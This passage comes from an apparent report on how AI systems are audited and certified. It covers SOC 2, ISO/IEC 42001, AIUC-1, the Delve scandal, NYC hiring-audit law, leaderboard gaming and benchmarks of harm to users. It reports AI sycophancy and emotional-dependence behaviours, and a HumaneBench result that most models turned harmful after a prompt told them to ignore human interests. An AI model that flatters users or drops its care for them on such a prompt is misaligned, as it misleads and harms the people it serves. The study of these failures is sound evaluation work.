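ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to run its AI. It requires a vendor to have a process for assessing how its AI could affect individuals, groups and society, and to document the results. For the wellbeing chatbot, a good assessment would list delayed medical care as a risk and describe how the vendor plans to limit it.

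The certifier checks that the vendor has an assessment process and follows it. It doesn't check whether the assessment was right by asking the chatbot about chest pain, and the vendor doesn't have to publish its findings.

A certificate normally lasts three years. At the first audit, the certifier reads the vendor's documents to judge whether the vendor is ready, then checks whether staff do what the documents describe. The certifier returns at least once a year and carries out a fuller audit before renewing the certificate.

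Certifiers have their own rules. ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems, bars them from consulting on those systems and requires them to manage threats to their impartiality. They must also tell anyone who asks whether a certificate is valid and what it covers, so even an employee could check. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds requirements for certifying AI management systems, including what audit teams must know about AI and how much time they should spend. The rules on time may help prevent what happened in Gujarat, where fees fell below the cost of proper work.

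National accreditation bodies check certifiers against these standards, but accreditation is voluntary, and an unaccredited certifier can sell a certificate that looks much the same. Even an accredited certifier has a reason to be lenient, because the vendor chooses and pays it.

### AIUC-1, where the certifier also sells insurance

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-backed start-up, launched the AIUC-1 standard in 2025. It has more than 50 controls covering data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society. Unlike the other two products, AIUC-1 requires tests of what the AI system does.

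AIUC chose Schellman, an American audit firm, as its first authorised auditor. Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) describes a process that typically takes four to eight weeks. AIUC's staff first look for gaps in the vendor's safeguards and documents and help the vendor close them. AIUC then tests the agent for problems such as invented facts, harmful answers, data leaks and prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that the agent reads. Finally, the outside firm reviews the evidence and decides whether the agent meets the standard.

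The vendor has a good deal of control over what a certificate covers. Zeltser points out that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which product to submit and which of its tools and data flows to include. He also warns that a vendor can use documents alone to satisfy the controls on safety and societal harm that call for judgement. An employee who asks the model about a tight chest would care most about the safety controls.

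AIUC's incentives are unusual because it writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. Zack Korman, a critic cited by Zeltser, argues that this creates conflicts of interest at every step. For instance, an easier standard would bring in more certified vendors, who are also potential buyers of insurance. AIUC also tests agents it has just helped to fix, which the rules for accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers forbid.

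Schellman, the outside firm, provides some check. It stresses that it assesses and never advises, but it has an interest in promoting the standard because it earns money from audits against it. It also depends on AIUC to accredit it and on vendors to choose it, and it leaves the technical testing to AIUC.

AIUC's founders reply that the insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because AIUC would directly bear losses on the agents it certifies. Zeltser compares AIUC-1 with bond ratings paid for by issuers. A rating agency doesn't normally compensate investors when a highly rated bond defaults, whereas an insurer has to pay even if nobody can show that its tests were careless. In the model of false passes, this payout acts as a penalty even when nobody catches the auditor.

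How far this protects users depends on whose losses the policy covers. Insurance generally pays for what the policyholder loses or legally owes to somebody else. Harm to an employee therefore costs the insurer nothing unless it leads to a valid claim:

insurer's loss = c × H

Here H is the total harm, and c is the share of it that the insurer pays for. In a hypothetical example, an employer's chatbot leaks chat logs and plays down chest pain, and each fault causes $2 million of harm. The employer notices the leak, and claims cover 80% of the damage. Few people connect their illness with the chatbot, so claims cover only 3% of the medical harm. The insurer loses $1.6 million on the leak and $60,000 on the bad advice. It would be willing to spend nearly 27 times as much to prevent the leak as to prevent the bad advice, even though both did equal harm.

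If the policy excludes bodily injury, as many technology liability policies do, c is zero for the bad advice. An insurer can also protect itself without making the agent safer, by raising the premium, capping payouts or reinsuring some of the risk. So the founders' argument is persuasive for losses that businesses notice and claim for, but it gives employees little reason to think AIUC would look hard for medical mistakes.

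### The Delve affair

Delve, a start-up founded in 2023, sold software to prepare companies for SOC 2 and similar examinations, and promised to use AI to get them through in days. It raised $32 million in July 2025 at a valuation of $300 million and said in January 2026 that it had over 1,000 customers, according to Sherry's *The Delve Scandal* (2026), a report for the business magazine Inc.

In December 2025, an anonymous email told a few hundred of Delve's customers that anyone could open a Delve spreadsheet with links to their audit reports. Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, confirmed that a document linking to draft reports had been public, but assured customers that their reports were valid. On March 18, 2026, an anonymous writer who claimed to work for one of the customers published *Delve* (Deepdelver, 2026), a long article about the leaked files. The writer alleged that Delve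 wrote the auditors' conclusions itself and that audit firms signed them without proper checks. The writer also accused Delve of giving customers made-up evidence, such as minutes of board meetings that never took place.

The most quoted finding is that 493 of the 494 draft SOC 2 reports in the leak contained the same phrase about security software that scans devices. This doesn't mean that the reports were 99.8% identical, and it proves little by itself. The phrase came from the section in which a company describes its own system, where a shared template would produce the same wording.

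Deepdelver also compared the leak's 259 Type II drafts, which give the results of tests over a period of months. According to all 259, the auditor couldn't test how the company deleted departing customers' data because no customers had left. Even if each company independently had a 90% chance of losing no customers in that time, the chance that all 259 kept every customer would be about one in 700 billion. Somebody almost certainly copied this result from one draft to the next.

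Copied text in a draft does no harm if the auditor replaces it after doing the tests. Deepdelver compared some of the drafts with the signed reports and found the same wording in both. If Deepdelver is right, the auditors either didn't do the tests or didn't record what they found. Their working papers would help show which of these happened.

In *Response to Misleading Claims* (2026), Delve denied the accusations. It said that it doesn't issue audit reports, and that independent, licensed auditors test the controls and issue the final opinions. It said customers could choose their own auditor or one from Delve's network. It also said that overlapping language was to be expected because many companies adopt the same set of controls, and that the board minutes were templates for customers to edit.

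Delve's answer is a reasonable explanation for the 493 matching phrases but not for the 259 matching test results. Delve says customers receive a draft to edit before the auditors test the controls, but it did not explain why the leaked drafts already contained the results.

In a later statement, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, Kaushik apologised to customers and wrote that Delve had grown quickly and fallen short of its own standards. The company was offering free re-audits, removing audit firms that didn't meet its standards and halting any automation that interacted with audit work. But Kaushik also said that an attacker had bought Delve's service under false pretences, taken internal data and used it for a smear campaign.

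Sherry reported speculation that Deepdelver might have links to a competitor. Such a link would be a reason to distrust how Deepdelver selected and interpreted the evidence, but it wouldn't make the spreadsheet a forgery, and Kaushik described the spreadsheet as Delve's own.

Some customers began checking for themselves. Wispr Flow's chief technology officer said an internal audit had found gaps between the company's policies and its practices. This somewhat supports the claim that Delve's customers were less secure than their paperwork suggested, but it doesn't show who wrote the audit reports. Bland, which builds AI agents for phone calls, hired an independent auditor to review its controls.

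On April 4, Delve's co-founder Selin Kocalar confirmed that the company had parted ways with Y Combinator, the start-up accelerator that had backed it (Analytics Drift, *Delve Removed from Y Combinator After Fake Compliance Scandal Rocks AI Startup*). In May, Fortune's *Greenboard raises $15.5 million Series A to keep compliance from slowing down business* (2026) still described the accusations against Delve as allegations.

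Deepdelver's article also gives an unusually detailed account of buying a SOC 2 report and using it to sell. The writer claims that Delve first asked for $15,000, then dropped to $6,000 when the company mentioned a competitor, with ISO 27001 and a penetration test (an authorised attempt to break into a system) included. The company could publish a trust page listing many security measures before it had done any work.

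Many of the company's prospective customers then accepted the SOC 2 report without reading it. Others asked for documents such as the penetration test report. The company couldn't provide that report because it had never had the test, and it lost several deals. If this account is true, these customers found the problem by asking for the evidence behind the SOC 2 report. In *The Delve Scandal*, a commentary from the law firm Jackson Lewis, Lazzarotti also warned companies not to treat a vendor's SOC 2 report as a box to check.

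### Accountants' warnings about fast reports

Accountants worried about this trade before Deepdelver's article appeared. In February 2026 the Journal of Accountancy reported that dozens of software companies were marketing SOC 2, some promising results in weeks or even hours. Terry O'Brien, a director at Schellman, said that some reports were identical except for the client's logo. Other accountants feared that auditors were accepting claims from clients that they should have tested.

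The accountants quoted mostly work for established firms that compete with the cheap ones, so they have a commercial interest in this complaint. The software companies argue that they have made SOC 2 more accessible and efficient. But relying on referrals gives an auditor more reason to be lenient. An auditor who gets 300 clients a year from one software company, at $2,000 each, risks losing $600,000 a year if that company's customers start to complain.

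The Journal of Accountancy's *SOC Engagements* (2026) warned that auditors' deals with software companies could pressure them to subordinate their judgement, or give them a financial interest through the way fees are set. AICPA's *Ethics Staff Insights* (2026) said such deals could pose significant threats to compliance with the accounting profession's code of conduct.

The AICPA also changed its guidance on peer review, in which accountants inspect a sample of another firm's work. In May 2026 it told reviewers that looking at a single SOC 2 file was often not enough, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*. If a firm seems to work unreasonably fast, reviewers may now select about five examinations and compare them. Identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests across these examinations are a sign that the firm has not followed professional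 standards. The firm may then have to change its quality controls or let an outside party review its completed work. The AICPA planned to start contacting the reviewers of firms with SOC 2 practices in June.

Comparing reports is an easy way to catch copying, and might well have flagged the matching test results in the Delve drafts. It would be less effective against an auditor who invents different results for each client. Peer reviewers mainly examine the auditor's files, so catching that would take back-checks like those in Gujarat.

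### What an employee gains and what an employee learns

When done properly, these examinations find faults that would hurt users and get them fixed. Suppose the SOC 2 auditor finds that a contractor who left the chatbot vendor in March can still open the chat logs. The vendor closes the account, which makes employees at every company that uses the chatbot safer, although they never hear about it and could never have found the fault themselves. An employer with 200 software suppliers couldn't inspect each one, so it makes sense for many customers to rely on one examination.

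Demand from customers also helps the vendor's security staff get money and time for this work. Sean Linton, who chairs the AICPA's working group on SOC 2, told the Journal of Accountancy that companies that care about security value a proper examination because its findings help them improve. AIUC-1 could bring similar benefits. If an update let prompt injections make the chatbot reveal private conversations, the flaw could harm the employee as well as the vendor, and quarterly tests might catch it soon after the update.

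The employee learns much less than this from the badges. Suppose the vendor has all three, and the employee with the tight chest sees them on the sign-up page. The SOC 2 badge suggests that an accountant examined some of the vendor's data controls, but the employee normally can't find out which ones or what exceptions the accountant found. The ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows that the vendor has a process for considering harm to people like this employee, but not what the vendor concluded.

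The AIUC-1 certificate is the most relevant, because AIUC tests for harmful and invented answers. But the vendor may have submitted a different agent, such as one that handles billing questions. Even if the vendor submitted the wellbeing chatbot, the employee doesn't know how often the chatbot failed, or whether the testers would have counted suggesting a breathing exercise for a heart problem as harmful.

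The employer can find out more easily. Zeltser advises buyers to identify the exact agent, tools, model versions and data flows that an AIUC-1 audit covered, and to ask for evidence from the latest quarterly test. An employer that did this would know whether the certificate applied to the chatbot it was about to give its staff, but would still need to ask the vendor whether anyone had tested what the chatbot says to a person with chest pain.

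## What gets tested: risks to the buyer and harms to the user

Suppose the employer does ask about chest pain, and the vendor replies with an audit report. An independent firm held 1,000 test conversations with the wellbeing chatbot and scored them honestly. The chatbot passed because it met the agreed criteria in at least 95% of them. But only 40 of the conversations involved a medical warning sign, so the chatbot could have mishandled all 40 and still scored 96%.

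The reforms that cut false passes in Gujarat wouldn't help here, because the problem is what the vendor and the auditor agreed to test. A second examiner who applied the same criteria to the same conversations would get the same accurate result.

### Five decisions before the first test

Anyone planning an audit first has to decide which harms count. Bogen describes a range of approaches, from open-ended exploration, which can turn up unexpected problems, to a check against one defined measure, which more readily leads to action. A vendor that needs a report for a customer will probably prefer a defined measure that the customer cares about. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research which found that end users are often an afterthought in tools for responsible AI. The paper's own assurance process covers end users and affected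 communities, but somebody has to choose to use it.

The next decision is which version to test, because a lab's model can behave differently once a vendor adds its own instructions. In late 2025, HumaneBench, a benchmark from a group called Building Humane Technology, tested whether 15 models put users' wellbeing first. ForkLog reported that all 15 behaved acceptably under normal conditions, but 67% began to act harmfully after a simple prompt told them to ignore human interests. Only GPT-5, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1 still behaved well after that prompt. No wellbeing vendor would write such a prompt, but one might tell its chatbot to keep people talking.

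The choice of test users matters too. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in matched conversations with simulated teenagers and adults. On average, the models avoided harmful behaviour slightly more often with teenagers. But they were 26.7 percentage points less likely to offer teenagers small steps to try alone, a difference that an average across all the criteria would hide.

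The length of the conversation tested also matters. In one ImpactBench test, a simulated user asked GPT-5.6 Terra to help weigh a dull, secure job against a better one in another city. The model first gave a balanced framework for comparing them. When the user grew frustrated and demanded a definite answer, it replied, "Turn down this offer." When challenged, it admitted that it had sounded too certain and went back to discussing the trade-offs. An auditor who read only the first or only the last answer would have seen nothing wrong.

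Finally, the vendor and the auditor need a pass mark. Bogen advises evaluators to set it before the test, since anyone who has already seen a score of 96% can decide that 95% was enough. The vendor and the auditor also need to decide whether good answers in one area can make up for bad ones in another. A separate pass mark for the 40 medical conversations would have exposed the fault in the example at no extra cost.

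### What the standards count as harm

Vendors and labs usually start from the risks listed in published standards and safety frameworks. The table shows how far five of these documents cover six harms to the person in the conversation. "Partly" means the document names a related or narrower harm. "Vendor decides" means the document has the vendor identify its own risks, which may or may not include this harm.

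| Harm to the user | SOC 2 | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery and agreement with false beliefs | Absent | Vendor decides | Vendor decides | Absent | Absent |
| Emotional dependence | Absent | Vendor decides | Vendor decides | Absent | Absent |
| Manipulation | Absent | Vendor decides | Partly | Absent | Partly |
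| Poor response to a crisis | Absent | Vendor decides | Partly | Absent | Absent |
| Steering towards a sponsor | Absent | Vendor decides | Partly | Absent | Absent |
| Unsuitable content for children | Absent | Vendor decides | Partly | Absent | Absent |

AIUC-1 comes closest to covering these harms. LatticeFlow's list of the standard's controls includes one that requires safeguards against harmful outputs such as high-risk advice, offensive content and deceptive content. A bad reply to a suicidal message could count as high-risk advice, and a hidden sponsorship as deceptive content. Flattery and dependence are not on the list, though a vendor could add them to the risk categories it must define and test itself. An online summary of another part of the standard, *Society*, mentions people misusing the agent to manipulate others, but not the agent manipulating its own user.

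A good argument for letting vendors define their risks is that it avoids wasting money on irrelevant tests. An agent that answers billing questions, for example, doesn't need a test of how it handles a suicidal teenager. But this approach also lets a vendor whose income depends on usage decide whether heavy use counts as a risk.

Some of the standard's priorities may reflect who shaped it. 6clicks' *AIUC-1* says that its creators worked with industry experts, academic institutions and security chiefs from Fortune 500 companies. Security chiefs are accountable for leaks and attacks, but they would be unlikely to lose their jobs because a chatbot flattered a user. The newsletter Resilient Cyber reviewed the standard's sections, and the newsletter's author was "least excited about" safety because the subject is opaque and subjective. That complaint about measurement is fair, but it also shows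 how a harm can get less priority because it is hard to measure.

The two frontier frameworks leave out most harms to individual users for a different reason. They deal with catastrophes. OpenAI's defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. It tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. The April 2025 revision dropped persuasion as a tracked category and left it to other company policies. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework that September, but only where it could cause harm on a severe scale. The harm to an employee who drifts away from a partner after months of flattery falls far below either threshold.

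A company may still run tests that the table marks as "absent." OpenAI, for example, announced in October 2025 that it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard tests before release. But a company that adds a test voluntarily can also drop it, and it decides which results to publish.

### Flattery and its effect on people's judgement

Researchers can measure these harms, even if the standards rarely require it. The most careful work concerns sycophancy, models' tendency to agree with and flatter users. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do, and then tested how that endorsement affects people.

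The first part of the study used three sets of text. On 3,027 requests for everyday advice, human advisers endorsed the asker's action 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48% higher on average, which probably means percentage points, judging by the paper's chart. The second set had 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of these. The human figure is 0% because the team picked only posts where the community had judged the poster to be wrong, so the gap exaggerates how much more lenient models are than people in general. The result still shows that the models often approve of conduct that other people condemn. The third set had 6,560 statements about harmful or deceitful acts, of which the models endorsed 47%.

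In the main experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers randomly assigned them to a version of GPT-4o that flattered users or one that did not. On a seven-point scale, those who got the flattering version rated themselves about one point more in the right than the others did, and half a point less willing to apologise or put things right. They also rated its answers about 9% higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to use it again.

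However, the team had instructed the unflattering version to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", according to Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), an earlier version of the paper with the same title. Some of the difference may therefore come from its criticism making people doubt themselves. The study had no neutral version for comparison, partly because participants often took neutral replies as approval. It also measured only what people intended to do, not whether they later apologised.

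Telling people they were talking to a machine didn't protect them. In a separate experiment with written scenarios, 801 participants read identical advice, and the researchers told some of them that it came from a person and others that it came from an AI. People trusted the supposed AI less, but its flattery changed their view of the conflict just as much. Labeling the wellbeing chatbot as an AI would probably do little about this problem.

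A US National Science Foundation fellowship funded the lead author's work, and the researchers declared no competing interests. They proposed that regulators require audits of this behaviour before release. They ran their tests from March to August 2025, and GPT-5 was among the newest models they covered.

### Newer models in longer conversations

ImpactBench, published by Archiwaranguprok and colleagues in October 2026, is more recent and tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. It turned each of 809 criteria from 26 benchmarks, including HumaneBench, into six scenarios, for a total of 48,540 conversations across the ten models. In each conversation, one model played the user and was told to press for a failure over up to six turns. Another model then read the transcript and decided whether the behaviour had occurred.

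Overall the models showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7% of the relevant tests but avoided the harmful behaviour in only 53.1%. These are averages for the four benchmarks closest to the harms in the table above:

| Benchmark | What it concerns | Showed the desirable behaviour | Avoided the harmful behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional Dependence | Attachment to the chatbot | 62.8% | 35.0% |
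| HumaneBench | Respect for users' wellbeing | 64.4% | 34.0% |
| VERA-MH | Response to suicide risk | 67.1% | 60.0% |
| KORA | Risks to children | 73.0% | 55.6% |

The models did much worse on some individual behaviours. They avoided excessive flattery in 36.7% of conversations, pet names in 13.3%, and inviting the user to come back or keep talking in 1.7% (one in 60). Across all the criteria, GPT-5.6 Terra avoided harmful behaviour 68.4% of the time and DeepSeek V4 Flash 29.8%, so a vendor's choice of model could matter a good deal to the employee.

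The simulated user was trying to cause a failure, so the scores don't mean that chatbots harm people half the time in ordinary use, and the researchers warn against reading them as everyday rates. The team also converted HumaneBench into a harder, longer test, so its row is not evidence that models have got worse since 2025.

The criteria are open to argument too. Models did well at giving useful health information but avoided the harmful health behaviours only 34.9% of the time, largely because they offered diagnoses or recommended medication without a clinician. But an employee with a tight chest might be grateful for a chatbot that said "this could be your heart". The outside experts who reviewed some of the conversations often disagreed with each other, most of all about what counts as helping someone learn. They judged the examples adequate tests of the criteria in 20 of 33 assessments.

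Another doubt is that GPT-5.6 Luna, which judged whether each model passed, was also one of the ten models tested. It ranked second at avoiding harm, just behind Terra, another OpenAI model. Claude Sonnet 5, which played the user, was also tested. A model might favour answers that resemble its own, and the reported checks don't rule this out, although the judge agreed with the majority of human experts in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed.

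MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* reports that Google.org, Google's charitable arm, supported the project. Google's two models still came seventh and ninth out of ten at avoiding harm, so the money did not buy them a good score. Funding could still affect which questions researchers ask, and the best protection here is that anyone can read the criteria and transcripts. Building Humane Tech says on its site that HumaneBench's makers seek sponsors, so readers should ask whether any sponsor sells a model on the list.

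### When users like what harms them

Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study preferred the chatbot that made them less willing to apologise. Labs train models partly on people's ratings, so if people rate flattery highly, training will tend to produce more of it. The vendor has little reason to object, since frequent visits help it renew its contracts. A test that penalised flattery would cost money and might lead to changes that users like less.

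In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI later explained that its tests had looked good and that users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had felt that something was off, but the release checks included no specific test for sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update anyway.

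The episode also supports the other side. Users noticed the flattery, complained loudly, and got a change within a week, which is how a market is supposed to work. But they noticed because the flattery was crude. Participants in the experiments often described the flattering chatbot as objective, fair or honest, and people who see a chatbot that way don't complain about its flattery.

Users' satisfaction should be one criterion in an audit of a wellbeing chatbot, but not the only one. Auditors shouldn't overrule users about what they like. Many people want encouragement, and a chatbot that argued with every complaint about a manager would be useless and unpleasant. But somebody who asks for advice about a quarrel usually wants to know how it looks from outside, and will rate the answer on the assumption that it tells them. If the chatbot would have approved of almost anything, a high rating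 is weak evidence that the user got what they came for.

### Chatbot Arena and the best of 27 tries

Chatbot Arena, the best-known public ranking of AI models, depends on this kind of preference. It began in 2023 as an academic project and lets anyone type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Its operator, LMArena, became a company in 2025 and started selling evaluations to AI developers that September, so it earns money from companies whose products it ranks.

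Before the sales began, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) had already found that Arena let a few large developers test many variants of a model in private and publish only the score they preferred. The paper used data on two million votes and 243 models. Meta tested 27 private variants in the run-up to its Llama 4 release.

Picking the best score inflates it even if every variant is equally good. Suppose that luck alone shifts each score up or down, with a standard deviation of 10 points. A company that submits one variant gets its true score on average. With 27 equally good variants, the expected best result is about two standard deviations above the truth, so

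published score ≈ true score + 2 × 10 = true score + 20

The company gains 20 points without improving anything. An honest rival that submitted once gains nothing.

LMArena replied that it invited all developers to submit more models, and that one developer's decision to run more tests didn't make the system unfair to the others. It also saw no point in showing scores for models the public couldn't use. It objected that the simulations behind the criticism treated a company's best variant as lucky, when it might be better than the others.

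Both sides have a point. If the variants differ in quality, choosing the best one is ordinary product development, and new votes after release will gradually correct for luck. This works only if the company releases the model it tested. With Llama 4, Meta tuned one version to please voters, which scored well on Arena, and released a different version to the public. LMArena said Meta should have made this clearer, and it tightened its own rules. After Singh and colleagues published their paper, LMArena also said it would work on a new way of choosing which models appear in votes. Singh and colleagues had asked for more, including permanent publication of every score and a limit on private variants, such as three at a time.

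Their second complaint was about unequal access to data. They estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the votes and prompts, while 83 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) shared 29.7%. Developers can use such data to train for the test. In an experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70% lifted its win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%. Several members of the team worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and felt that Arena had shown its models too rarely. That gives them a motive to criticize Arena, though the count of private variants doesn't depend on it.

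Even perfectly fair Arena rankings would be weak evidence of how a model treats the employee. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that such rankings measure how persuasive a model is to typical users on typical questions, rather than how it performs in long conversations with real consequences. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026), another preference study, supports this. People comparing two models called a tie only 10% of the time when choosing an overall winner, but 65% of the time on trust, ethics and safety. Whether the models were equally good on these qualities in those conversations or people couldn't tell, the overall vote mostly reflected something else.

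Audits are open to the same kind of selection. A vendor could privately commission five tests of its chatbot, each with slightly different questions, and publish only the best result on its website. Every report would be accurate, but a reader could not know about the other four.

### How many conversations an auditor needs

An auditor with the right criteria can still miss a harm by holding too few conversations. If a failure occurs with probability p in each conversation, and the conversations are independent, the chance of seeing at least one in n conversations is

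1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 1,000 conversations, an auditor needs to test 2,995 conversations (ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.999)). Dividing three by the failure rate gives approximately the same number. With 500 conversations, the chance of seeing this failure is only 39%, so an auditor who found nothing would have learned little about it.

Even a failure that occurs once in 1,000 conversations will occur about 50 times if 5,000 employees each have ten conversations with the chatbot.

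The formula holds only if each conversation is an independent random sample of real use and the auditor recognises every failure. Sending the chatbot the same message about insomnia 3,000 times, or 3,000 light rewordings of it, doesn't meet the first condition. If an automated judge catches only 80% of failures, the auditor needs about 3,750 conversations. If the judge also wrongly flags 5% of good answers, it will flag nearly 190 of them along with three real failures, and someone will have to read them all.

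Rare harms often fall on a small group, which makes a random sample a poor way to look for them. Suppose 1% of users are in a mental health crisis and the chatbot fails 10% of them. That is again one failure in 1,000 conversations overall. A random sample of 2,995 conversations would include only about 30 with people in crisis, and the auditor would pay for nearly 3,000 with people who were not at risk. If the auditor tested only conversations that involve a crisis, 29 would give the same 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

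Measuring how common a failure is takes many more conversations than finding one example. With 300 crisis conversations, an auditor could estimate the 10% failure rate to within about 3.4 percentage points, but a random sample would need 30,000 conversations to include that many. ImpactBench used six conversations per model for each criterion. Researchers can find broad patterns in that data by combining hundreds of criteria, but six conversations are too few for an employer to judge which of two models handles a particular kind of crisis better.

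Targeted samples also have weaknesses. The auditor has to know which groups to look for, and actors or simulated users may not write as people in distress do. The auditor also needs to say which group the result covers, since a 10% failure rate among people in crisis could be misread as the rate for all users. A vendor would prefer to quote the same chatbot's overall success rate of 99.9%.

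## Audits that companies must buy by law: hiring software and large platforms

A vendor that buys audits voluntarily can choose the auditor, the test and the results it shows customers. A law can remove some of those choices by requiring an audit, prescribing what the auditor measures and making the company publish the result. New York City has done this for hiring software since 2023, and the European Union has done it for the largest online platforms. Both laws still let the company that needs the audit choose and pay the auditor.

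### Two voluntary audits of hiring software

Before New York's law, two makers of hiring software had bought audits and advertised the results. HireVue sells software that scores applicants' recorded video interviews. In January 2021 it announced the findings of an audit it had commissioned from ORCAA, a consultancy founded by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil. ORCAA examined only HireVue's ready-made assessments for early-career jobs. The announcement quoted ORCAA's conclusion that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". Anyone who saw only that quotation could easily assume that ORCAA had examined all of HireVue's products.

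The other company, pymetrics, screened applicants with short computer games. It paid Northeastern University about $104,000 for an audit by a team of computer scientists. The team published its findings in 2021 in a paper written with pymetrics staff. They read the company's source code and confirmed that the software tested its models for racial and gender bias as pymetrics claimed. They did not examine whether people who did well at the games also did well at the job.

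Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a reporter who tried an AI interview app, answered every question in German, and scored 6 out of 9 for English competency. An app this unreliable could pass a bias audit by treating men and women identically, while still rejecting good applicants of both sexes for no reason.

### What New York requires

New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021, and its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it in July 2023. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), an employer may use an automated tool for hiring or promotion only if the tool has had a bias audit and the employer gives the required notices. The auditor must be independent, and the audit must be less than a year old. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit on its website.

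Employers must obtain the audit, although most lease their hiring software from vendors. The city has power over employers within its borders but not over software companies elsewhere.

The auditor has to calculate an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two:

impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the highest group's selection rate

Suppose 200 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the software advances 100 of the men and 45 of the women. The selection rates are 50% and 45%, so the women's impact ratio is 0.45 ÷ 0.50 = 0.9. If the software had advanced only 36 women, their ratio would be 0.72.

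American regulators use a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, under which a ratio below 0.8 suggests that a selection method may be discriminating. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer whose tool scores 0.5 can publish that figure and keep using the tool, though other laws against discrimination still apply. The audit also doesn't have to cover age or disability.

When a tool gives applicants a score instead of a yes or no, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. *Local Law 144* (Filippi, Zannone and colleagues, 2023) showed that this measure can miss bias because it ignores how scores are spread above and below the median. For example, if 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the impact ratio is a perfect 1. But if the employer interviews only people who score over 90, and 20 men and five women do,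 women get interviews at a quarter of the men's rate. The researchers worked for Holistic AI, a firm that sells these audits and would have to use the measure they criticised.

### How an employer decides whether the law applies

The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way.

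Two employers could therefore use the same software and have different duties. An employer that weights the software's score at 40%, the interview at 35% and experience at 25% has to buy an audit, but one that weights the score at 35% and the interview at 40% does not have to. Applicants can't see these weights and have no formal way to challenge the employer's view of what they are.

Employers have used this freedom. In NYSSCPA's *New York City's Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short* (2024), Ben Fichter, whose firm ConductorAI has audited tools for a few dozen vendors, described the usual argument that the law doesn't apply because the tool doesn't entirely replace human decisions. But a tool that leaves some of the decision to humans can still fall under the law if it carries the most weight. The city's original proposal would have covered most such tools. *Auditing Work* (2024),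 an interview study of the new auditing trade, reports that participants in the rule-making said vendors and large employers had lobbied for the narrower wording.

### What employers published

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students at Cornell University acted as job seekers in the autumn of 2023. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer's website looking for an audit and a notice about automated tools. Across 391 employers, the researchers confirmed 18 audits and 13 notices. Among the 267 that were advertising jobs in New York at the time, they found 14 audits and 12 notices.

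The other employers did not necessarily break the law. An employer might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool falls outside the law, or might have hidden the audit well. The researchers called this "null compliance", because nobody outside the company can tell whether a missing audit breaks the law. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and one said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs.

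In the audits that employers published, only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, the threshold set by the four-fifths rule. But several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it, and some thought that many or most tools on the market would fail the rule. An employer has a financial reason to hide a bad result. A single violation costs at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a published ratio of 0.6 could help applicants win a much larger discrimination case.

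Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, later gathered every audit they could find up to November 2024. They had 116 audits, in 44 reports from 31 organisations, and 53% of the audits included at least one ratio below 0.8. That figure is a share of audits, so it can't be compared directly with the earlier nine in 386, which is a share of ratios. The earlier reports contained about 30 ratios each. If each ratio independently had a 2.3% chance (nine in 386) of being below 0.8, about half of such reports would include at least one.

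Some of the figures in the larger collection meant little. Auditors may use "test data" when an employer has too few real applicants, and 16% of the reports used it. In one case, the auditor used a random number generator to produce the applicants' scores. In another, the test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate.

Employers may also pool their data with other users of the same software. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted reports on HireVue's tools that appeared to share some results. Employers set different cut-off scores, so an applicant can't tell from pooled figures how a particular employer treats people.

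Missing data caused the most trouble. In 83% of the audits, the employer did not know the race or sex of some applicants, and the auditor left those people out. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If s of a group's n known applicants were selected, and x applicants have no recorded group, the group's true selection rate lies between

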